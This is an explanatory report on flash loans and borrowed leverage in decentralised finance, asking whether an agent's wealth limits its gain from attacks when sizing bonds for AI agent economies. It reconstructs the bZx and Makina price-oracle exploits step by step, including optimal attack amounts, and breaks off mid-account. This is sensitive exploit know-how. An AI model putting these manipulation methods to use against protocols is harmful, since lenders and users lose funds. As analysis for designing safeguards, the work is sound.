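# Flash loans and borrowed leverage as amplifiers of profit from protocol attacks

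## Lending, prices and votes on a blockchain

A flash loan is an uncollateralised loan that a borrower takes out and repays inside a single blockchain transaction; if the borrower cannot repay, the loan never happens. Since 2020 attackers have used flash loans, borrowed votes and leveraged positions to take money from financial services that run on blockchains, sometimes thousands of times what they had paid in themselves. These cases bear on whether an agent's wealth limits how much it can gain by causing harm. For example, if a person or a piece of software owns $10,000, is the most it could gain from an attack some multiple of $10,000?

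A bond is money that an agent deposits and forfeits if it defects, which here means breaking rules that others rely on in order to profit. How large the bond should be depends on whether the agent's wealth limits what it can gain. If it does, a small bond is enough for a poor agent, but if the agent can borrow to get past that limit, a small bond leaves it with almost nothing to lose and a great deal to win. Designers of economies for AI agents already propose such deposits. In *AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for governing such an economy, the prototype's registration stake is about $2.50. In the model, an agent has a 12% chance of remaining willing to defect after paying it, because the stake is a "negligible deterrence" to an attacker with a valuable target. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) sets budget ceilings for agents and suggests enforcing them with escrow or forfeitable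 deposits of computing time, but leaves the detailed design to later work.

### Contracts and tokens

A blockchain is a database of transactions shared by many computers, which add new transactions to the end in blocks. Mandin (2025), in *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, describes a transaction as a signed series of instructions that changes the state of this database, in the simplest case by moving coins from one account to another. On Ethereum, which holds most of the value in this market, and on compatible chains, transactions are atomic, meaning that either every instruction takes effect or the network undoes them all. The sender of a failed transaction loses only the processing fee, known as gas.

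A smart contract is a program that sits at an address on the blockchain, can hold money, and runs whenever a user or another contract calls it. A token is an entry in a contract's ledger, which records how many units each account has. The contract moves those units when their holder instructs it to. ETH is Ethereum's own currency, WBTC is a token that stands for bitcoin, and a stablecoin is a token meant to keep the same price as an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar.

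Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of protocols, or groups of smart contracts, through which people lend, borrow and exchange tokens without a bank or broker. It aims to replicate many of the economic functions of traditional finance, according to *Cryptocurrencies and decentralised finance* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The sums involved are modest by banking standards. Eurofi's *Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* estimated that DeFi contracts held $95–100 billion in March 2026, around 4% of the value of all cryptoassets, and EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026) gave a figure of $83.95 billion for 30 October.

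### How a pool of tokens sets a price

A stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. Many decentralised exchanges instead use an automated market maker, a contract that holds reserves of two or more tokens and sets their price by a formula. The simplest formula is the constant-product rule. If the contract holds *x* units of one token and *y* of the other, every trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged, fees aside.

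*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with a pool that holds 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, so the price is 1 ETH per WBTC and the product is 100. A trader pays in 10 ETH, which brings the pool to 20 ETH. To keep the product at 100, the pool must now hold 5 WBTC, so the trader receives the other 5. The trader has paid 2 ETH per WBTC, double the initial price. The gap between the expected price and the price paid is called slippage, and here it is 100%.

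The next buyer faces a higher price of 4 ETH per WBTC, because the pool now holds 20 ETH and 5 WBTC. In general, a trader who pays in a fraction *f* of the pool's reserve multiplies the price by (1 + *f*)². Here *f* is 1, so the price quadruples. The same trade moves the price less in a deeper pool. In a pool with 1,000 of each token, 10 ETH would buy 9.9 WBTC and raise the price by about 2%.

If the trader sells the 5 WBTC back before anyone else trades, the formula returns their 10 ETH less the exchange's fees, which Mandin puts at between 0.05% and 1% on popular exchanges. Pushing the price becomes expensive when other people trade first. While the pool pays 4 ETH for a WBTC that costs 1 ETH elsewhere, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price differences between markets) will sell WBTC into it until the price comes back down, and they leave with ETH that the first trader put in. Someone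 who wants to distort the price therefore needs a lot of money, but may need it only for an instant.

### Borrowing against collateral

*DeFi lending* (Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues, 2022) explains that because DeFi borrowers are anonymous, protocols can't check their income and credit history as a bank can, so they require collateral worth more than the loan. The minimum on the major platforms is typically between 120% and 150% of the amount borrowed. The collateral factor expresses the same rule as the share of the collateral's stated value that its owner may borrow. This share is about 83% when the minimum is 120%, and 67% when it is 150%.

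Suppose the agent's $10,000 is 5 tokens worth $2,000 each. With a 120% collateral minimum, it may borrow up to $8,333, and it borrows $8,000 in stablecoins. The protocol also sets a lower threshold for liquidation, which is 110% in an example from Aramonte and colleagues. Once the collateral is worth less than $8,800, which happens when the token falls below $1,760, anyone may repay the agent's debt, seize the collateral and keep a share of what is left over. That profit normally attracts liquidators quickly enough to protect the lender, but not always. Lenders on Venus, a lending platform, were left with more than $100 million in credit losses after a price manipulation attack.

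The size of this loan depends on the token's price of $2,000. A smart contract cannot directly access information from outside its blockchain, so it reads the price from a source called a price oracle. The oracle may be a third party that publishes prices on the blockchain, or a contract that copies the exchange rate of an automated market maker. Aramonte and colleagues point out that whoever runs an oracle can corrupt the contracts that rely on it. If the oracle copies a pool's exchange rate, anyone with enough money to move that rate can do the same. If the oracle's price rises fourfold, as the price did in the example from Qin and colleagues, while the token's value elsewhere stays at $2,000, the agent's 5 tokens support a loan of $33,333. If the agent takes the loan and disappears, the lender is left with collateral worth $10,000. According to Mandin, attacks on price oracles are the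 most common kind of exploit involving flash loans.

As long as the price is right, though, ordinary DeFi credit does keep an agent's reach in proportion to its wealth. A borrower can spend the loan on more of the same token, deposit that as well, and borrow again. With a collateral factor *c*, wealth of *W* then supports at most

*W*(1 + *c* + *c*² + …) = *W*/(1 − *c*)

of assets, which is three times *W* under a 150% minimum and six times *W* under a 120% one. Real borrowers stop well short of this. In *DeFi leverage* (2024), a BIS working paper, researchers followed individual accounts on the major Ethereum lending platforms and found that assets overall typically came to between 1.4 and 1.9 times the borrowers' own equity. For the agent with $10,000 that means $14,000 to $19,000 of assets. Aramonte and colleagues make the same observation as a complaint: credit of this kind serves only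 people who already own something.

### Leverage

Leverage is exposure larger than the capital the holder has at stake. A trader can get it by borrowing repeatedly or, more directly, by margin trading. In margin trading, the platform lends the trader most of the money for a position and keeps control of the assets so that it can sell them if the trader's stake runs low.

If the agent puts its $10,000 into a 5x position, it has $50,000 exposed to the price. A 10% rise earns it $5,000, or 50% of its stake. A 10% fall costs it the same amount, and a 20% fall wipes out the stake. The platform will try to sell before that point. If the price drops 30% before the platform sells, the position has lost $15,000. The agent loses its $10,000, and somebody else must cover the remaining $5,000. The holder's loss is therefore limited to the stake, while the gain keeps growing with the price. The lender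 can manage this risk in an honest market, but the risk becomes much bigger when the holder can move the price.

### Votes

Many protocols also issue governance tokens, whose holders vote on changes to the protocol's rules and in some cases on how to spend its money, usually with one vote per token. BIS's *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021) argued that some central decision-making is inevitable in DeFi because somebody has to govern it, and in practice a small number of holders have most of the power. A European Central Bank working paper (2026) on four large protocols (Aave, MakerDAO, Ampleforth and Uniswap) found that their governance tokens were highly concentrated, with around half or more of the holdings linked to the protocols themselves or to exchanges. The top 100 addresses control more than 80% of the voting power, according to PYMNTS's *ECB Blockchain Report Challenges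 DeFi's Decentralization Claims*. The data come from late 2022 and mid-2023, as The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* notes, so the distribution may have changed since. A simple count of tokens gives a borrowed token the same weight as one that its holder bought and means to keep. Unless the protocol has some further safeguard, someone may therefore be able to get a majority by paying only to borrow the tokens for as long as the vote lasts.

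### Own capital, victim loss and net take

News reports of an attack usually give one dollar figure, which may refer to different things. Own capital is the money the attacker put at risk, excluding anything borrowed or taken from the victim. Victim loss is what the protocol and its users lost, valued at prices before the attack. Net take is what the attacker kept after loan repayments, fees, failed sales and returned funds. Net take is the relevant figure for sizing a bond because it measures the attacker's incentive, while victim loss measures the harm and can be much larger.

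An attacker can gain much less than the lenders lose, as in the first attack on bZx, a protocol for lending and margin trading, in February 2020. Qin and colleagues reconstructed the attack from blockchain records and found that the lenders lost 2,330.86 ETH while the attacker gained 1,193.69 ETH, or 51% of the loss. Most of the difference was initially left in a pool on Uniswap, an exchange, where the attack had moved the price so far that the next trader could pay in 1,233.79 ETH and take out 60.65 WBTC. At the average price of 39.08 ETH per WBTC that the attacker paid over the following two days, that trade would make a profit of about 1,136 ETH, nearly all of the difference. In the second attack, three days later, the lenders lost about 2,700 ETH and the attacker kept 2,381.41 ETH, or 88%.

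The attackers' own capital is harder to determine. The transaction fees were $132.36 in the first attack and $118.79 in the second, but the first attacker also spent 4,377.72 ETH over those two days to buy back WBTC, repay a loan and recover 5,500 ETH of collateral. They may not have needed any money of their own for this, because the first transaction had left them with 71.41 ETH and each repayment released collateral that could pay for the next. A sharp price move could still have cost them much of the gain. Strictly speaking, that gain was the victims' money, so it does not count as the attacker's own capital, but the fee alone does not reflect the risk of losing it.

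The estimates of profit and loss also vary with how the assets are valued. Qin and colleagues give the first attacker's profit as about $350,000, but it comes to $316,000 at the ETH price they state, $264.71. Their figure for the lenders' loss uses the average rate over the two days after the attack. At Uniswap's rate just before the attack, the loss would be about 2,461 ETH.

Totals across many attacks have all these problems too. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, puts victims' total losses from incidents between April 2018 and April 2022 at $3.24 billion, which is not a measure of the attackers' income. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) subtracts any funds that the attacker returned or the victims recovered. If an attacker later returned everything, the attack counts as zero by that method, but at full value in any tally that ignores refunds.

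## How a flash loan works and what limits its size

In ordinary DeFi lending, borrowers can take larger loans by posting more collateral. A flash loan needs no collateral, because the lender's contract checks for repayment before the transaction can take effect.

### From request to repayment

A borrower has to take out a flash loan through a contract, because there is no time to act by hand between receiving the money and repaying it. The borrower writes this contract, which Mandin calls the facilitator, to contain every step they want to carry out, then sends one transaction that runs it. The facilitator requests an amount of a token from the lender's contract, which transfers the tokens and calls the facilitator back. The facilitator then makes its trades. When it finishes, control returns to the lender's contract, which collects the loan and any fee.

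The order of these calls protects the lender. Ethereum's technical standard for flash loans gives the borrower temporary control of the transaction while the lender's contract is still running, so the lender's contract finishes after the borrower's trades. According to the documentation of Aave, a large lending protocol, its contract then pulls the amount owed from the facilitator. If the tokens are not there, that step fails and the network undoes the whole transaction, including trades on exchanges unrelated to the lender.

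Suppose a facilitator borrows $1,000,000 at a fee of 0.05%. It must hold $1,000,500 when its trades are done. If it holds only $1,000,400 and the borrower has not added $100 of their own, the transaction reverts, which undoes both the loan and the trades.

### Why the lender can ignore who is borrowing

Qureshi (2020), in *Flash Loans*, compares a flash lender with an ordinary lender, who charges for the risk of default, the risk of running short of cash while the money is out, and the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. A flash lender faces none of these. The blockchain processes transactions one at a time, so nobody else can ask for the money while it is on loan.

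The lender therefore has no reason to care about the borrower's wealth or identity. In the Bank of England staff blog post *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei note that a bank would normally want proof of identity, proof of income and collateral, and that a flash lender needs none of them. The lender still bears the risk of a fault in its own contract, which Qin and colleagues set aside when they call the loan risk-free.

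The borrower also risks little, because the lender's fee is due only if the transaction succeeds, although gas must be paid either way. Saggers and colleagues examined 60,000 flash loan transactions on Aave and found that they used about 15 times as much gas as a standard DeFi transaction because they involve so many operations. The gas cost is still small compared with the loan. Mandin found a median of $0.03 across 11 blockchains, most of them cheaper than Ethereum. The main barrier is skill, since borrowers have to write the facilitator and find a profitable use for it.

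### Three designs and their limits

Mandin separates three designs, which differ in where the money comes from and so in how much of it there is.

In a basic flash loan, the borrower draws on a pool of deposits and repays in the token they borrowed. They can borrow up to the pool's balance. Qin and colleagues put Aave's pool at more than $1 billion in September 2020. Aave reported deposits of $55 billion at the end of 2025, but a single flash loan could not draw on all of it. Any money already out on ordinary loans was unavailable, and Aave spreads its deposits over several blockchains, while a transaction runs on only one. The largest flash loan that Saggers and colleagues found on Aave was $2.1 billion, in October 2021. Four of the five largest loans were used to fund attacks.

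A flash swap borrows from the reserves of an automated market maker. The borrower can take out one token and return another, provided the pool ends up worth at least as much as before by its own formula. In the earlier pool of 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, someone who borrows 5 WBTC can return either 5 WBTC or 10 ETH, plus a fee. The pool's balance of a token limits how much of it can be borrowed, and repaying in the other token becomes very expensive near that limit. Borrowing 9 WBTC, for example, would mean returning 90 ETH plus a fee. Flash swaps offer a wider choice of tokens than loans from lending protocols, because exchanges usually hold many more kinds.

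With a flash mint, the lender is a token's issuer, which creates new units for the loan and destroys them on repayment, so the loan isn't limited by the size of a pool. Mandin's main example is MakerDAO, the issuer of the stablecoin Dai. MakerDAO's governance sets the maximum, and an issuer that set none would be limited only by the largest number its contract can store, 2²⁵⁶ − 1 tokens. However large the loan, the borrower can buy only what other people's contracts hold. In the same small pool, 990 ETH buys 9.9 of the 10 WBTC, and any further ETH could buy at most the remaining 0.1 WBTC.

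Borrowers can also combine loans from several pools in one transaction. Qureshi estimated in February 2020 that all the pools together would supply more than $50 million. DefiLlama (2026) put the value in all DeFi contracts at $74.05 billion in July. That is a very loose ceiling on what pools could supply today, because no single transaction can reach every blockchain.

The amount of gas that fits in a block also limits how much computation a flash loan transaction can do. Qin and colleagues worked out a more profitable version of the second bZx attack. Their version would have needed 11.3 million gas, which fitted into a block when they wrote the paper but not in February 2020, when the attack took place.

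### The price of a flash loan

Once a lender has written the contract, each extra loan costs it nothing, so competition has pushed fees down. *Flashot* (Cao, Zou and Cheng, 2021) lists fees of 0.3% at the exchange Uniswap, 0.09% at Aave and practically zero at dYdX and bZx. Aave's *Flash Loans* gives 0.07% for the second version of the protocol and 0.05% for the third. Of the 93 lenders in Mandin's data, 18 never charged a fee.

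Lenders earned over $90 million from flash loans, about 0.003% of the amount lent by Mandin's calculation. At that rate, borrowing $10 million costs $300. Excluding the loans Mandin identified as exploits, lenders earned about $60 million, so roughly a third of the income came from attacks. Blockworks' *Aave's Q3 showed resilient revenue and calmer rates* describes flash loans and liquidations as a comparatively small part of Aave's revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

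### Own money or a flash loan?

Someone who could fund a trade themselves still has to decide whether to borrow. In Mandin's model, a trader combines own capital *K* with a flash loan *F* to exploit an opportunity that turns up with probability *p* in each period. If it does, the trade earns π(*K* + *F*), and the trader pays a fee *r* and extra gas *g* on each dollar borrowed. Own capital has to sit ready all the time, so it costs the market interest rate *i* whether or not anything turns up. The trader chooses *K* and *F* to maximise

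*p*[π(*K* + *F*) − *F*(*r* + *g*)] − *iK*

Each dollar of the trader's own capital costs *i* in interest per period but is used in only a fraction *p* of periods, so each use costs *i*/*p*. Each use of a borrowed dollar costs *r* + *g*, the loan fee plus gas. The trader funds the whole trade from the cheaper source, which is the flash loan when *p* is below *i*/(*r* + *g*). The model therefore predicts that traders will use flash loans when opportunities are rare, interest rates are high, and fees and gas are low.

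For example, suppose that idle money could earn 5% a year, or 0.0137% a day, and that a flash loan costs 0.05%, ignoring gas. The threshold is then 0.27 opportunities a day, so borrowing is cheaper than keeping money ready for a trader who finds fewer than about one every four days. A trader who expects a single opportunity in a year would give up 5% by keeping their own money ready, but would pay 0.05% for the flash loan.

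The model treats gas fees as proportional to the loan. In practice they depend on the number of operations, so they are a smaller fraction of a large loan than the model implies. The model also leaves out a motive for borrowing that Qureshi describes. Exchanges may later refuse to accept an attacker's own money if it was used in the attack, whereas borrowed money goes straight back to the pool.

Mandin's trader can also hold unlimited capital at the rate *i*, but the agent from the previous section has only $10,000. If we cap *K* in the model, an agent too poor to fund the whole trade borrows until the last dollar earns only *r* + *g*, regardless of its own wealth. As long as the lenders have enough to lend, an agent with $10,000 and an agent with only gas money therefore put the same total into the trade. Their profits differ only by the small amount the poorer agent pays to borrow the extra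 $10,000.

### Growth and uses

The idea came from Marble, a start-up that presented itself as a bank made of smart contracts. It announced "flash lending" on 17 July 2018, according to crypto.news' *Introducing Marble*. Mandin credits Aave with the first successful version. Aave's first flash loan, on 17 January 2020, was for $33.10 and seems to have funded an arbitrage. By late February, Aave had issued barely more than $10,000 in flash loans, according to Qureshi.

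In 2024, borrowers took out 10 million flash loans worth over $2 trillion. Mandin counted nearly 24 million loans worth over $3 trillion on 11 blockchains by January 2025. These totals count the same money each time it is lent, and a pool can lend its whole balance many times a day, so they don't indicate how much one borrower can get at once. The newer figures, from CryptoNews' *Aave Leads DeFi for 3 Months with $7.5B Flash Loan Volume*, cover only one lender and roughly the first half of 2025, so they don't indicate whether the whole market grew or shrank.

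Over 75% of the loans in Mandin's data funded arbitrage. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a trader borrowed 2.048 million USDC (a dollar stablecoin) on 31 July 2020, exchanged it for Dai in one pool, exchanged the Dai back in another, and kept 16,182 USDC. Most loans are far smaller. The median arbitrage loan is around $100 or less, while loans used in exploits average millions of dollars.

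Qureshi expected arbitrageurs to use flash loans only rarely. They compete through bots that constantly find opportunities, and most of those who borrowed from Aave in its first weeks paid more in fees than they kept as profit. Those early results fit Mandin's model at a fee of 0.09%, and the later growth fits it too, since fees fell. But many arbitrageurs probably still use their own money. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) identified 20.5 million arbitrage transactions on three blockchains between September 2023 and July 2025, more than the roughly 18 million arbitrage loans that Mandin's percentage implies for 11 blockchains over five years.

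Flash loans also fund liquidations. Cao and colleagues show that in November 2020 a bot flash-borrowed about 46 million Dai to liquidate another user's loan on the lending protocol Compound. Other borrowers use flash loans to move their own debts. Qureshi describes someone who owes 40 Dai against $100 of ETH and wants a cheaper lender. The borrower takes a flash loan of 40 Dai, pays off the debt, deposits $60 of the released ETH with the new lender, and sells the other $40 to repay the flash loan.

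These categories are approximate. Mandin labelled a loan as arbitrage if its transaction included at least two swaps and used only swap-related contracts, without checking whether the trader made a profit. A loan counted as an exploit only if Mandin could match it to a published report. More than 13% of loans fitted no category, and because their average size was close to that of exploits, Mandin suspects that many were unreported attacks.

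### What atomicity is worth to a trader

Atomicity also removes the risk that prices change between buying and selling. Qin and colleagues tried to measure this benefit by simulating arbitrages on 6.4 million real Ethereum transactions. They inserted up to 5,000 other transactions between the purchase and the sale, then subtracted any change in the asset's general price to isolate the effect of the delay.

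With 5,000 transactions between the two trades of an arbitrage, the average profit fell by $123.49 in the market for Dai and ETH, with a 95% confidence interval of ±$1,375.32. In the market for ETH and MKR, MakerDAO's governance token, it fell by $1.77 ± $10.59. Both intervals include zero, so the simulation doesn't establish that atomic arbitrage earns more on average. The case for atomicity is that the trader never ends up with only one of the two trades completed.

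### What a flash loan cannot fund

A flash loan cannot fund a position that has to outlast the transaction. The borrower can't use it to hold a token overnight or to send money to a conventional exchange and wait for a trade there. Requiring users to leave their money in place until the next block is enough to prevent them from using a flash loan, and several defences rely on this.

A flash loan can help open a lasting position if other money repays it before the transaction ends. Suppose the agent with $10,000 wants the most leverage allowed by a 150% collateral minimum. It flash-borrows $20,000, buys $30,000 of tokens, deposits them as collateral, takes out an ordinary loan of $20,000 and repays the flash loan. Fees aside, it now has $30,000 of assets, or three times its wealth, the same leverage it could have reached by borrowing and depositing repeatedly.

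Aave lets some borrowers turn a flash loan into ordinary debt instead of repaying it. They need enough collateral of their own, or another user's agreement to let them borrow against that user's collateral.

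## Moving a price with a flash loan: the bZx attacks

An attacker can use a flash loan to distort a price, exploit the distorted price and repay the loan, all in one transaction. Attackers did this to bZx twice in February 2020, using thousands of borrowed ETH. How much they could gain depended on how much it cost to move the price and who bore that cost.

### The cost of moving a price

Paying a fraction *f* of the reserve into a constant-product pool multiplies the price by (1 + *f*)², fees aside. If the pool holds *x* of the asset that a trader pays in, multiplying the price by *m* therefore takes

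*x*(√*m* − 1)

If *x* is $10 million, doubling the price takes $4.14 million and quadrupling it takes $10 million. The agent with $10,000 could raise this price by only 0.2% with its own money, but a $4.14 million flash loan is small for a large lending pool.

If the trader sells the tokens back in the same transaction, they lose only the fees, about $25,000 at 0.3% for each of the two trades. That is still more than the agent owns, but it can pay the fees from what it earns while the price is wrong.

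Keeping the tokens is more expensive. In a trade that multiplies the price by *m*, the average price paid is √*m* times the starting price, so the trader has spent $4.14 million on tokens that were worth $2.93 million beforehand. The loss is

*x*(√*m* + 1/√*m* − 2)

or $1.21 million in this example. Holding a false price over several blocks costs more again, because arbitrageurs keep trading against it.

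An attacker who moves a pool's price profits only if someone else trades or lends at the false price, because buying from the pool and selling back to it can't make money by itself. In both attacks, bZx's lenders did this.

### The attack of 15 February 2020

The first attacker used the lenders' money to push up the price of WBTC, then sold WBTC at the higher price. Qin and colleagues reconstructed five steps, all in one transaction:

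1. The attacker flash-borrowed 10,000 ETH from dYdX, a trading platform.
2. They deposited 5,500 ETH with the lending protocol Compound and borrowed 112 WBTC against it.
3. They gave bZx 1,300 ETH as the stake for a 5x short position, a bet that ETH would fall against WBTC. bZx added 4,337.62 ETH from its lenders and spent the whole 5,637.62 ETH on WBTC at Uniswap.
4. They sold their 112 WBTC to the same Uniswap pool for 6,871.41 ETH.
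5. They repaid the flash loan with a fee of 0.0000001 ETH and had 71.41 ETH left over.

The third step, in which bZx bought WBTC on Uniswap, caused the loss. The pool held 2,817.77 ETH and 77.09 WBTC, a price of 36.55 ETH per WBTC. bZx paid in almost exactly twice the pool's ETH reserve, so by the formula the price rose about ninefold. bZx received only 51.35 WBTC, at an average price of 109.79 ETH, three times the starting price. The attacker then sold WBTC at an average of 61.35 ETH, well above the market price.

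The attacker still owed Compound 112 WBTC. They bought that amount over the next two days for 4,377.72 ETH and got their collateral back. They never recovered the 1,300 ETH stake, because the WBTC in the bZx position was worth less than the position's debt. The gain was therefore

6,871.41 − 4,377.72 − 1,300 = 1,193.69 ETH

Leverage made the attack profitable. bZx paid 3,630.86 ETH more for its WBTC than the tokens were worth at the price the attacker later paid. The attacker bore 1,300 ETH of this excess and the lenders bore the other 2,330.86 ETH. Selling WBTC at the raised price brought the attacker 2,493.69 ETH more than it cost to buy back. The attacker therefore made about 1,194 ETH, but would have lost about 1,137 ETH if they had paid the whole excess. The flash loan supplied the stake and the collateral, but it wouldn't have produced a profit without the leverage.

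bZx's code included a check that should have rejected a position whose debt exceeded its value, but the contract did not invoke the check properly. Quantstamp's *Market Dynamics of the 1st bZx Hack* concludes that the attack needed both this bug and the manipulation of the market. The steps themselves were not exotic. Varma, in *bZx attack translated into mainstream finance*, finds that each one is quite common in conventional markets.

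The second part of the attack took 74 more transactions, which the attacker kept small to avoid pushing up the price of WBTC again. During those two days, each rise of 1 ETH in the average price of WBTC would have reduced the gain by 112 ETH. Above 49.10 ETH, the 112 WBTC would have cost more than the 5,500 ETH of collateral they released, and the attacker would have done better to abandon the collateral and keep the 71.41 ETH. The attacker had also borrowed close to Compound's limit, about 113 WBTC by the paper's figures, so liquidators might have seized some of the collateral first. The attacker could have lost nearly all of the gain, but would not have owed anyone money.

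### The attack of 18 February 2020

Three days later, an attacker made bZx overvalue collateral held in sUSD, a dollar stablecoin from the protocol Synthetix. bZx's price oracle used the exchange rates of a Uniswap pool and a token reserve on the exchange Kyber, and anyone could trade with either.

The attacker flash-borrowed 7,500 ETH, this time from bZx itself, and spent 540 ETH on sUSD at Uniswap and 360 ETH on sUSD at the Kyber reserve. The Uniswap pool held 879.757 ETH, so by the formula the purchase should make sUSD 2.6 times as expensive, lowering the rate from about 277 to about 106.2 sUSD per ETH. Qin and colleagues recorded a rate of 106.05. The Kyber reserve, which sets prices by a different formula, ended at 108.44. bZx used the higher of the two rates. The market rate was still 268.30, so bZx valued sUSD at 2.47 times its market price.

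Synthetix was still selling sUSD at the market rate, and the attacker spent 3,517.86 ETH to buy all 943,838 sUSD it had on offer. They then deposited their total of 1,099,841 sUSD with bZx, borrowed 6,799.27 ETH against it, repaid the flash loan and kept 2,381.41 ETH. The transaction fee was $118.79. The attack had no second part, so the attacker took no price risk.

The profit on an attack like this has a simple form. Let *V* be the market value of the collateral, *m* the factor by which the attacker has inflated its price, and *k* the collateral that the lender demands for each unit of loan. The attacker borrows *mV*/*k* and abandons the collateral. If *C* is the loss from moving the price, the gain is

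*V*(*m*/*k* − 1) − *C*

bZx demanded 150%, so *k* was 1.5, and the attacker needed to inflate the price by more than half before the loan was worth more than the collateral. At 2.47 they were well past that point. The sUSD had a market value of about 4,099 ETH, which is 2,700 ETH less than the loan. Moving the price accounts for the 319 ETH between the lenders' loss and the attacker's gain, since the first 900 ETH had bought sUSD worth only 581 ETH at the market rate.

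The attacker used that sUSD as collateral instead of selling it back to the two exchanges, as in the round trip described earlier. A sale would have returned at most about 900 ETH, while the same sUSD, valued as collateral at the inflated price, supported about 964 ETH of the loan.

Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* puts the lenders' loss at about $800,000, while *bZx Second Hack*, an online account of the attack, puts it at about $600,000. Much of the gap comes from the ETH price. The lower estimate values the borrowed ETH at $1.7 million, or about $250 per ETH. At the price of $282.91 given by Qin and colleagues, and with each sUSD worth a dollar, the loss is about $824,000.

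### What limited the gain

Neither attacker chose the most profitable amounts. Qin and colleagues worked out how much each could have made with the same sequence of steps. They wrote each step as a function that takes the state of the contracts and an amount chosen by the attacker, and returns the new state. Chaining the functions gives the final profit as a formula in those amounts. A standard solver then looks for the amounts that maximise the profit without taking any balance below zero or having any contract pay out more than it holds.

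Nobody else can change the state during the transaction, so an attacker can calculate the result in advance. The solver took 6.1 milliseconds on average for the first attack and 12.9 for the second.

| Version | ETH the attacker put to use | Gain in ETH |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 February, as carried out | 6,800 of 10,000 | 1,194 |
| 15 February, best amounts | 3,926 of 10,000 | 2,779 |
| 18 February, as carried out | 4,418 of 7,500 | 2,381 |
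| 18 February, best amounts | 4,963 of 7,500 | 6,324 |
| 18 February, best amounts that fitted into a block | 4,692 of 7,500 | 4,167 |

The best version of the first attack uses less money than the real one and earns more than twice as much, but it raises the stake at bZx from 1,300 to 1,456 ETH. For each ETH of stake, bZx added about 3.34 ETH from its lenders, so the larger stake would have used up all 4,858.74 ETH that bZx had to lend. More capital could not have pushed the price further by this route.

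The other change is to sell less WBTC. In the best version, the attacker borrows and sells about 51 WBTC, which brings the Uniswap price back down to 39.08 ETH, the cost of replacing each one. The real attacker sold 112, and the price had fallen to 11.50 ETH by the end, so they sold the last of their WBTC for less than a third of what it cost to buy back. Many bots quickly moved to take the profit left in the pool, Korantin Auguste, a former Google engineer who analysed the attack, told The Block in *bZx exploit*.

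In the second attack, the real attacker had already bought all the sUSD on sale at Synthetix, and the model's best version of the attack buys the same amount. It gains more by moving the price further, spending 899 ETH at Uniswap and 547 ETH at Kyber. That is 545 ETH more than the attacker spent on this, and the model estimates that it would have added more than 3,900 ETH to the gain. Other people's contracts again limited the attack, through the amount of sUSD on sale and the amount of ETH that bZx could lend. The result implies a loan of about 11,287 ETH, slightly more than the 11,086 ETH that the paper lists as available, so the exact figure is doubtful.

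Qin and colleagues also ran their versions on a copy of the blockchain from just before each attack. The first failed at a stake of 1,456 ETH. At 1,344 ETH, the largest stake that worked, the flash loan transaction earned 1,958 ETH, compared with 71 in the real attack. They didn't test the later repayments to Compound, but at the paper's prices those would have brought the total to about 2,430 ETH, roughly double the real gain. The second version earned 6,262 ETH, close to the model's prediction, but would not have fitted into a block in February 2020. Spending less to move the price, with only 460 ETH at Kyber, made it fit but reduced the gain to 4,167 ETH.

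The paper's dollar figures for these results are less reliable than its ETH figures. It values the best version of the first attack at $829,500, which is a rounded $350,000 multiplied by 2.37, but that version's 2,779 ETH is worth about $736,000 at the ETH price the paper states. For the second attack, it lists $1.1 million next to the gain of 6,324 ETH, but that gain is worth about $1.8 million at the stated price. The $1.1 million matches the 4,167 ETH version at the ETH price implied by the paper's dollar value for the original attack.

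Qin and colleagues conclude that extra capital would not have raised the return on either attack, because the protocols had too little liquidity for a larger effect. A flash loan let attackers without enough money of their own reach the same maximum return as rich ones. The best version of the first attack needed 3,926 ETH, or just over $1 million, so a wealthy trader could have carried it out without a flash loan.

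The result covers two attacks whose steps were already known. The optimiser does not find new attacks efficiently, because it would have to try every combination of actions, and someone has to model each action by hand. For these two attacks, at least, knowing which steps to combine was harder than getting the money.

### Returns of several hundred thousand per cent

The paper describes the two attacks as having returns "beyond 500k%", but its own figures support this only for the second, where a profit of $634,900 on a fee of $118.79 is a return of about 534,000%. In the first, a profit of about $316,000 on a fee of $132.36 is a return of about 239,000%, or about 264,000% using the paper's rounded profit of $350,000.

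These percentages are a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is, because the denominator is only the gas fee. If gas had cost half as much, both returns would have doubled, with almost no change in the profit or in the lenders' losses. Capping an agent's possible gain at its wealth times some maximum return would require a multiplier in the thousands, and the right multiplier would change with the price of gas. The amounts of ETH that bZx could lend and of sUSD on sale would have given a more useful limit, and both were visible on the blockchain before the attacks.

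### Makina, January 2026

Attackers were still moving prices with flash loans six years later, and the loans had become much larger. On 20 January 2026, someone used this method against Makina, a protocol that manages users' assets and issues a token called DUSD. *Makina Incident Analysis*, by the blockchain security company CertiK, reconstructs the transaction, in which the attacker borrowed 280 million USDC: 160.6 million from the lending protocol Morpho and 119.4 million from Aave. The target was a pool on the exchange Curve that held only 5.13 million USDC.

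The pool priced DUSD using Makina's share price, which is the value of the assets Makina manages divided by the number of DUSD in existence. Makina's contracts calculated part of that value from the current balances of other pools on Curve. Anyone could trigger an update at any moment, according to Rekt's *Makina*, an anonymous account of the attack. Trading in those other pools could therefore change the price of DUSD without anyone buying or selling DUSD there.

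The attacker first put 110 million USDC into the target pool, depositing 100 million and spending 10 million on 9.2 million DUSD. The other 170 million went into the pools that Makina's contracts used for their valuation. One of Makina's positions then appeared to be worth $19.4 million, up from about $3.1 million, and an update raised the share price from 1.01 to 1.33. At the new price, the attacker sold the DUSD for 12.8 million USDC and withdrew the deposit for 100.7 million, a total of about 113.4 million. The attacker then reversed the trades in the other pools and repeated the cycle until the target pool had no USDC left.

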